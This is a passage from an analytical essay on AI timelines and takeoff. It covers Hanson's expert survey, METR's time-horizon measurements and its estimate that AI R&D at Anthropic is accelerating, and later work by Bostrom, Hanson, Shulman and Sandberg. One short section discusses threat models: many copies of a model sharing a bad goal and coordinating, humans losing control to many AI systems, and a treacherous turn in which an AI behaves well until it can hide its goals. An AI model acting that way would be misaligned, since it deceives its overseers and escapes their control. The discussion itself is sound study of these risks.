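| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Yes, in the last five years |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | Yes |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Less than 0.5% | No answer recorded |

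Hanson reached his estimate of two to four centuries by assuming a constant pace. A field that covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years needs 400 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 10% needs 200. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts about 15 experts in his sample. Extending their answers in a straight line gives an average of 372 years, while the same method gave 36 years in a larger and more systematic survey.

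Hanson took care to ask about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because otherwise the experts might have counted only the parts that had gone well. But his method also assumes that the pace stays the same. If a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, or a quarter of a percentage point per year, the remaining 95% takes 380 years at that pace. If the pace doubles every five years instead, it takes about 29. Hanson's own data already gave some reason to doubt that the pace was constant. According to AI Impacts, four of his experts thought progress was getting faster, three thought it was steady, two thought it was slowing down, and six gave no answer.

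The survey also treated the subfields as separate problems, each needing its own solution. Instead, one kind of system, the large language model, made rapid progress on many of them at once. At the 2012 conference, Hanson was most impressed by a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges thought 26.7% of its sentences were true. Today's general models do much better, though they weren't built specially for the task. Robotic grasping has improved more slowly, much as Dollar's answer suggested.

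Hanson has not moved his dates much. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that human-level AI was at least a century away and that it was too early for building a field of AI safety to be useful. More recently, he wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that artificial general intelligence "probably won't be here until 2150". He wrote that he had left graduate school for Silicon Valley because of exciting AI demonstrations he read about in 1983, and that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He concluded that people are bad at judging how far the field still has to go.

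It was a sensible lesson to draw from sixty years of disappointments, but it is a much weaker argument now that AI systems do long pieces of paid work as well as give demonstrations. His other expectation, that emulations could well arrive first, looks wrong for the same reason.

### What AI could do in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes about 50% of the time. The time horizon on METR's original chart doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much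 longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that models were still improving quickly but had become harder to measure.

The clearest gains are in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models do worse when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for the gap is that developers can easily reward a model during training for code that runs, but not for choosing a promising research question.

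Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compared the horizons forecasters derive from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. This is a strong objection to reading a horizon of several working days as the ability to replace an employee for that long, but it doesn't show that progress has been slower than people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all been too pessimistic about the pace. Those who had been too optimistic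 were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly off.

For the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the most relevant question is whether AI is speeding up AI research itself. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to find out. They looked at internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

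| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall speed-up on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Speed-up on Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
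| Share of the speed-up that is due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

If Anthropic is moving at twice the old pace, AI would account for about 80% of the increase. METR acknowledges that this figure is a guess, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

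### Who was right about takeoff

Hanson expected progress to come from many competitors who trade and copy ideas, and so far that has happened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and all three companies depend on huge investments in chips, electricity and data. No small team has secretly written a program that rewrote itself and overtook everyone. AI progress has also been visible for years, which fits Hanson's claim in his AI Impacts interview that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late. The world economy is still growing at around 3% a year, nowhere near the doubling every few weeks that he predicted.

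Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on the technology. In 2008 Hanson praised Cyc and expected a capable mind to need an enormous stock of particular knowledge and tools. General learning systems succeeded instead, and they learned the particular knowledge from their training data. They now help build their successors, a feedback loop that Yudkowsky thought economists were leaving out. But he expected clever insights to matter most and underestimated how much computing power AI would need.

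Shulman's objection to Hanson has also gained some support. Shulman had asked what would happen if the leading project kept its best digital workers for its own research instead of selling them. Companies now do a partial version of this. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that these companies have internal models better than any the public can use, and run them with vastly more computing power. Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's report because the evidence could help other developers go faster. Removing it would be pointless if Anthropic's secrets had already leaked, as Hanson expected secrets to do.

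None of this settles whether one project could still pull far ahead. If AI doubles the pace of progress for everyone, a six-month lead amounts to a year of progress at the old rate, and at ten times the pace it amounts to five years. Close competition today is therefore only limited reassurance.

The outcome depends largely on whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman used computer chips as a guide. Since 1971 the number of people working to improve chips had risen about 18-fold, or four doublings, while chips had improved about a million-fold, or twenty doublings. Each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of performance. If better chips and software mean more AI researchers, returns like these would make progress accelerate. But chip research also had better equipment and far more money each decade,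 which weakens the comparison. Extra AI researchers in a laboratory would still have to share its computers for their experiments. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding too.

Informed people still disagree about what comes next, though less than they used to. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gives a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil expects full automation of work by about 2040, more than a century before Hanson's date. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues that AI will spread through the economy like other technologies unless something such as self-improvement breaks the pattern.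 Even then, he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. His view is close to what Hanson said about innovation in 2008, but on a much shorter timescale.

Seth Baum criticized *Superintelligence* for relying on an outdated picture of one runaway agent instead of many systems. His criticism fits AI so far. One reply is that the many systems are often copies of a few models. If training has given a model a bad goal, thousands of copies may share it, even while doing different jobs for different employers. They might then act together more easily than thousands of people would, for much the same reasons Shulman gave about emulations.

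Another reply is that humans could lose control to many AI systems as well as to a single one. Erdil and Kokotajlo both expect future AI systems to outnumber and outthink us, and they disagree partly about how those systems would treat us. Current models mostly seem well-behaved. This is doubtful evidence about much more capable models, because an AI that would later make Bostrom's treacherous turn would also behave well at this stage. But it is some evidence, since a badly trained model that was not yet clever enough to hide its goals should have shown them.

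### What the four have worked on since 2024

Bostrom published *Deep Utopia* a few weeks before FHI closed. In it he asks what people would live for if technology had solved all their practical problems. In 2026 he returned to a more urgent question in a working paper on the best time to build superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which leaves out the enormous future populations that dominate the argument in "Astronomical Waste".

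Suppose that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a 20-year-old's death rate people would live for about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody, building it raises average life expectancy when:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, because waiting may make the operation safer. But about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk is now 20%, someone who dies during a year's delay loses an 80% chance of a very long life, so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Safety research might easily achieve that at first, when there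 are obvious problems to fix, and then have less and less effect. Under many assumptions, Bostrom finds that the best plan is to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach, and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

The calculation is a much fuller version of his 2003 remark that speed matters a great deal on a person-affecting view. Its result depends heavily on that view, since someone who wants humanity to continue for its own sake, or who cares about their grandchildren's grandchildren, would accept a far longer delay. A person can also reasonably prefer a fairly safe 40 years to a gamble on 1,400, just as people turn down bets with good average winnings. Bostrom tests for this by giving less weight to extra years beyond the first few, which lowers the acceptable risk. A few companies would also be making the gamble on behalf of eight billion people, most of whom have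 never agreed to it.

Hanson is still at George Mason and has turned much of his attention to what he calls cultural drift. He argues that cultures used to improve partly because those with harmful habits lost wars, starved or had too few children. There were many small cultures, and most changed slowly. Now there are a few huge cultures that rarely die out, and activists and fashions change their values quickly. Harmful values can therefore spread for a long time before anything removes them. His main example is the worldwide fall in birth rates. He expects a shrinking population to innovate less, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, to inherit much of the world.

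Falling birth rates are well documented, but it is harder to show that cultural drift is the cause. Contraception, education and the cost of housing could explain much of the fall, and people may have good reasons for wanting fewer children. The argument also depends on advanced AI being far off, because a smaller human population need not slow innovation if machines can do most research within a few decades. Hanson's view of AI timelines is therefore important to his worries about culture, and recent events have weakened that view more than any other part of his thinking.

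Shulman has continued to explain his ideas mostly in conversation. In two long interviews with 80,000 Hours in 2024, he discussed how an economy and a government would work if AI could do every job. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs 0.2 cents an hour, a tiny fraction of what employers now pay for skilled thinking. If AI approached the brain's efficiency, companies would have a strong incentive to build as much of it as they could. The limit would then be how fast factories and robots could make more factories and robots. Today's AI uses far more energy than a brain for many tasks, so the figure describes what is physically possible and is not a forecast of prices.

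Sandberg, now at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, has spent years on a very long book called *Grand Futures*. The book is about how far a civilisation could travel, how long it could last, and how much it could compute within the laws of physics. He used the same approach in his 1999 Jupiter brain paper. Because the book mostly leaves open when any of this might happen, ten years of AI progress can neither confirm nor refute much of it.
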